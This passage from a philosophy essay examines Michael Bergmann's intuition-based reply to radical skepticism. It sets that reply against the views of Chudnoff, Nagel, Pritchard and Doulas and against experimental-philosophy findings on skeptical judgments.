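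Chudnoff thinks this underrates what we know. Mathematicians can now explain where Zeno went wrong. After *n* stages the runner has covered 1 − 1/2ⁿ of the course, or 1/2, then 3/4, then 7/8. These totals get as close to 1 as we like, and mathematicians define the sum of the infinite series as that limit. So infinitely many positive distances can add up to a finite one. Chudnoff adds that a person who has learned this better way to think about series may find it intuitive that such a sum is finite, so it would be backward for her to keep answering Zeno by pointing out that runners finish the course.

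He thinks epistemologists can answer the skeptic in the same way, using four general claims that he finds intuitive, though perhaps only approximately true:

1. If a person has an experience as of p, she thereby has prima facie justification for believing p.
2. If nothing defeats that justification, she is justified outright.
3. If she has a perceptual experience as of p, she has a way to form the belief that p, by taking the experience at face value.
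4. If nothing blocks this, such as doubt or the lack of a concept, she is able to form the belief.

Together these imply that Ruth can have a justified belief about the table, and they explain how. They also imply that the skeptic's principle is false. Chudnoff adds that the principle does not seem true to him, so he has no conflict to settle by comparing strengths. He also finds that way of settling such a conflict unattractive.

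But the first two claims are a form of dogmatism, which many philosophers who think Ruth is justified reject because of White's argument from probability or cases like Jill's. The mathematics of limits is not disputed in this way. Dogmatists, reliabilists and disjunctivists give incompatible accounts of what justifies Ruth's belief, but they agree that it is justified and are more confident of that than of their theories. In this respect, we are still closer to Zeno's contemporaries than Chudnoff allows.

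Echeverri is still right that Bergmann's response is missing something. He thinks the point of rejecting a skeptical premise is to better understand the norms by which people evaluate beliefs. Bergmann identifies a premise to reject, but his reason for rejecting it, that it conflicts with the judgment about Ruth, tells us little about what justification does require.

The two cases also differ in that anyone can watch a runner cross the line, while nobody literally sees that a belief is justified. Zeno would not have found this important, since he was defending Parmenides, who held that the senses mislead us about motion. But the difference means that the "observation" Bergmann relies on is itself an intuition about justification.

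### Assuming what is in question

The skeptic can object that Bergmann may not use the claim that Ruth's belief is justified as a premise, because that claim is what they disagree about. This would be a good objection if Bergmann were trying to convert the skeptic, but he describes his project as working out for himself what it is reasonable to believe. He thinks that trying to win over skeptics by argument is probably hopeless, and Nagel agrees. A skeptic who only asks questions and never asserts anything can always refuse the next premise, but Nagel thinks that examining our own ways of judging can protect people who have not yet adopted that attitude.

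People also often infer that an argument contains a mistake because its conclusion is false. A student who reads a "proof" that 1 = 2 can be sure that some step is faulty before she notices the division by zero, and nobody would accuse her of begging the question. The skeptic can reply that the student has independent ways to check that 1 and 2 are different, whereas nobody can check Ruth's justification without relying on more judgments of the same kind. But the skeptic's principle faces the same problem, because the skeptic also has to support it with epistemic intuitions.

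Bergmann's reply differs from the deduction that makes knowledge look too easy, which goes from "this table is red" to "it is not a white table under red light". Bergmann thinks that people rarely gain justification from that deduction. A person does so only if they already have many justified perceptual beliefs, have never considered whether those beliefs are reliably formed, and are noticing for the first time what the beliefs imply about their reliability. People usually reject deception hypotheses directly, because the hypotheses strike them as not worth taking seriously.

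### Strong convictions about strange beliefs

Relying on strong intuitions is a problem because people can have them about almost anything. Nagel points out that people with delusions may have overpowering feelings about what it is appropriate to believe, and that psychotic hallucinations can seem completely real. Suppose a man is certain that an impostor has replaced his wife, and finds it obvious that this belief is justified. His doctor suggests that such a belief requires evidence that an ordinary person would recognize. Using the same reasoning as Bergmann, the man answers that he is surer of his belief's justification than of the doctor's principle, so the principle must be false.

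Bergmann can answer with a distinction between two kinds of rationality. A belief is internally rational if the person responds as she should to her conscious mental states, including her intuitions. It is externally rational if, in addition, those states are ones she should have. The man's belief that he is justified may be internally rational, but it is not externally rational, because he would not have the intuition behind it if his mind were working properly. Bergmann is inclined to say that skeptics, likewise, can be responding sensibly to their intuitions but should not have those intuitions.

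The skeptic can press a parity problem against Bergmann like the one Louis Doulas raised in the symposium. Bergmann gives up on persuading opponents by argument because philosophers so rarely come to agree. But they disagree largely because their intuitions differ, and Bergmann's method also relies on intuitions. If long disagreement shows that argument is unreliable, it seems to show that intuition is too. Doulas also worried that Bergmann's approach is too isolated. Moore has a reason to wonder about his eyes if someone else fails to see the table, but an intuition seems more private.

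Bergmann replies that having an intuition is as public as seeing a table, since people can report both and find out whether others agree. He sorts philosophical intuitions by how close they are to common sense. The strongest and most widely shared are those people have before doing any philosophy, such as that some actions are morally wrong. Those that beginners have as soon as they understand a question, such as that a lucky true belief is not knowledge, are nearly as strong. Intuitions further from common sense, such as that every property has a set of things that possess it, carry less weight. Bergmann relies mostly on the first two kinds. The man with the delusion cannot appeal to agreement in this way.

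Doulas also called Bergmann's stance immodest, because Bergmann regards his own intuitions as objectively better than those of intelligent opponents. Bergmann replied that anyone who considers this stance inappropriate is also making a controversial judgment that intelligent people reject. Doulas therefore cannot easily avoid the immodesty he dislikes. But the parity problem remains, because the problem is that everyone is in the same position.

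The appeal to agreement is more helpful, at least for someone who is not trying to convince a skeptic. Ruth's judgment that she is justified fits what nearly everyone around her thinks, and the deluded man's does not. But to use this fact, she has to trust what she hears and remembers of other people's opinions. If she sets that aside, the difference between her and the man is whether their intuitions come from properly working minds, and neither of them can tell that from how strong the intuitions are. Bergmann's reply is conditional in the same way as the other externalist replies.

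### Whose common sense

People who want to side with common sense can still disagree about what it includes. Pritchard accuses Bergmann of treating the orthodoxy among contemporary philosophers as if everyone shared it. Moore said he knew he had hands and took this to be common sense. Wittgenstein objected that people do not ordinarily claim to *know* this, which, if true, means Moore misdescribed common sense. He compared Moore's claim to saying "good morning" in the middle of a conversation.

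Pritchard ends with Thompson Clarke's question of whether the skeptic examines "our most fundamental convictions" or the product of earlier philosophizing. We can ask the same about the intuition Bergmann uses against disjunctivism, that Ruth and her envatted twin are equally justified. Julia Smith, in *Intuitionist Anti-Skepticism, Evidence, and Disagreement*, argues that the role Bergmann gives to intuitions undercuts his claim to have a better reply than the disjunctivist. By Bergmann's own standard, disjunctivists who lack the intuition about the twins may have just as much support for their view as he has for his. Bergmann answers that even people who reject the intuition usually feel some discomfort, and that if some disjunctivists really lack it, their intuitions are probably less rational than his.

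That answer will not persuade many disjunctivists. But the objection concerns Bergmann's ranking of anti-skeptical views, and it weakens his case against the skeptic less. People do not need a theory of reasons to think that Ruth is sensible to set her bowl down on the table. Wittgenstein's observation about "know" is also weaker evidence than it looks. People seldom say that they know they have hands, but they also seldom say that they have hands, perhaps because both remarks are too obvious to be worth making.

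### Noticing who knows what

Nagel shares Bergmann's confidence in epistemic intuitions, but for a different reason. She treats them as products of "mindreading", the ability to tell what other people think and know. From the age of nine or ten months, infants respond to what others can and cannot see. By two, children regularly use the verb "know". They learn that a tall person knows what is on the far side of a fence, and that whoever looked in the box knows what is inside. Children use this ability to decide whom to ask, so it is useful only if it is fairly accurate.

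On Nagel's account, a judgment that someone knows something is trustworthy because it comes from a system that responds to knowledge, not because it feels obvious. The feeling comes from how quickly and easily the mind reached the judgment. Answers that come easily tend to be right, so the feeling is a useful sign, but it can mislead. In the "rotating snakes" illusion, for example, a printed pattern of colored rings seems to turn even to people who know it isn't moving.

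This answers the man with the delusion better than an appeal to strength does, because it explains why a strong conviction can be worthless. But it has drawbacks in an argument with a radical skeptic. Nagel's evidence comes from developmental psychology, which relies on perception and memory throughout. Also, children learned to notice who was in a good position to see something, and took it for granted that people in such positions know. They did not learn to judge whether perception *in general* yields knowledge.

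Bergmann accepts premise 2 of the argument from the gap, but Nagel would reject it because she thinks that perceptual beliefs respond to objects and not to experiences. They agree that Ruth is justified but disagree about which premise is false, so the judgment about Ruth supports rejecting the principle only for people who are confident of everything else in the argument.

### Turning the argument on intuition

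Bergmann's reply gives the skeptic a new target. An intuition that Ruth's belief is justified is a conscious mental state, and equally strong intuitions have been wrong. The skeptic can therefore apply the revised underdetermination principle that Bergmann framed for beliefs based on intuition:

1. Bergmann's belief that Ruth is justified in believing there is a table rests noninferentially on an epistemic intuition, and any justification it has depends on that intuition.
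2. He cannot independently see that his having the intuition entails that she is justified.
3. If so, his belief is justified only if he can infer it by good reasoning from the fact that he has the intuition.
4. He cannot do that, because he would need a reason to think that his epistemic intuitions are mostly right, and he has none that does not rely on them.
5. So his belief that Ruth is justified is itself unjustified.

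Bergmann answers as before. It seems to him much more strongly that beliefs based on clear intuitions can be justified without such an inference than that premise 3 is true, so he rejects premise 3. This reasoning is epistemically circular, but he thinks the circularity is as harmless here as in the case of perception.

The skeptic cannot easily object, because she has only intuition to support premise 3. If the argument succeeds, it removes her reason for accepting its main premise. As with memory, this does not prove the premise false, but it does prevent her from dismissing epistemic intuitions while using them to support her argument about tables. She would have to explain why intuitions about principles deserve trust and intuitions about cases do not, and the history of philosophy contains at least as many discredited principles as discredited judgments about cases.

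Chudnoff would instead reject premise 2. He thinks that when someone grasps that opposite angles are equal, her intuition can include an awareness of itself as *showing* her that they are equal. Nothing can show her this unless it is true, so she sees that having the intuition guarantees that the angles are equal. Reflecting on past mistakes can undermine this in some cases without affecting the others.

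Chudnoff's proposal has the same structure as disjunctivism about perception. A person with a mistaken intuition may also feel that she is seeing a truth, as people did who found it obvious that an infinite series could not have a finite sum. So Chudnoff has to say that some people see the truth while others only seem to. The proposal also looks stronger for geometry than for Ruth's table. A person who understands a diagram can often see *why* the angles must be equal, but it is less clear what the corresponding insight about justification would be.

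### Experiments on skeptical judgments

In *Metaskepticism* (2001), Shaun Nichols, Stephen Stich and Jonathan Weinberg challenged the assumption, usual among philosophers who appeal to intuition, that everyone shares their intuitions. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Skeptics* explains, skeptical arguments rely on intuitions about what knowledge or justified belief requires. If these intuitions vary between groups of people, the skeptic can't use them to support a conclusion about everyone.

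Nichols and his colleagues reported that students with less training in philosophy were more likely to say that a character knows he is not a brain in a vat. Philosophy courses may teach students to find the skeptic's premise plausible, or students who already find it plausible may take more courses. Training may also improve people's judgment, as it does with infinite series, in which case the beginners are wrong. The difference does not favor any of these explanations, although the first would support Pritchard's suspicion that part of what philosophers find intuitive comes from their theories.

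The argument also relied on differences between cultural groups in judgments about knowledge, which the same authors had reported in an earlier paper. Those findings now look much less secure, because Hamid Seyedsayamdost later repeated the studies and did not find the differences. The evidence that answers vary with culture is therefore weaker than the evidence that they vary with philosophical education.

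In *Skeptical appeal*, John Turri tested whether skeptical arguments attract people because of the kinds of belief they target. In two experiments, people judged inferred beliefs more harshly than perceptual ones, and more harshly still when the inferred belief was negative, that is, a belief that something is *not* the case. Skeptics often focus on beliefs that are both inferred and negative, such as Ruth's belief that she is not a handless brain in a vat. Turri concludes that people's evaluations are biased against this combination and that the skeptic exploits the bias.

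His results do not by themselves show that the harsh judgments are mistaken. It may be harder to establish by inference that something is absent than to see that something is present, in which case people would be right to be stricter about negative beliefs. To call the pattern a bias, we need an independent reason to think that the negative beliefs are as good as the others. The results also bear more on the argument from closure than on the argument from the gap. The closure argument concerns whether Ruth is justified in believing that she is *not* in a vat, while the argument from the gap concerns only her belief that there is a table, which is positive and does not seem to be inferred.

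A related approach explains skeptical doubts by a heuristic, a rough mental rule that usually works well. Ángel Pinillos defends such an account in *Replies to Commentators* (2024), where he also clarifies when people are and are not drawn to skepticism. This kind of explanation would count against the skeptic if the rule gives the wrong result for radical hypotheses, as the visual system does for the rotating snakes illusion. But to show that the result is wrong, we would have to know that the people who feel the doubt do have knowledge, and experiments on how people judge cannot establish this.

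None of these findings directly tests Bergmann's comparison, because participants judged whether people *know* things. A person can deny that someone knows she is not in a vat and still consider her entirely reasonable. Bergmann's comparison also requires that most people judge ordinary perceptual beliefs to be justified and that this judgment is stronger than any attraction they feel to the inferential underdetermination principle. A direct test would present the principle and the case to the same people and ask which they would give up. The results would show which judgment is stronger, but not whether the stronger one is more likely to be true.
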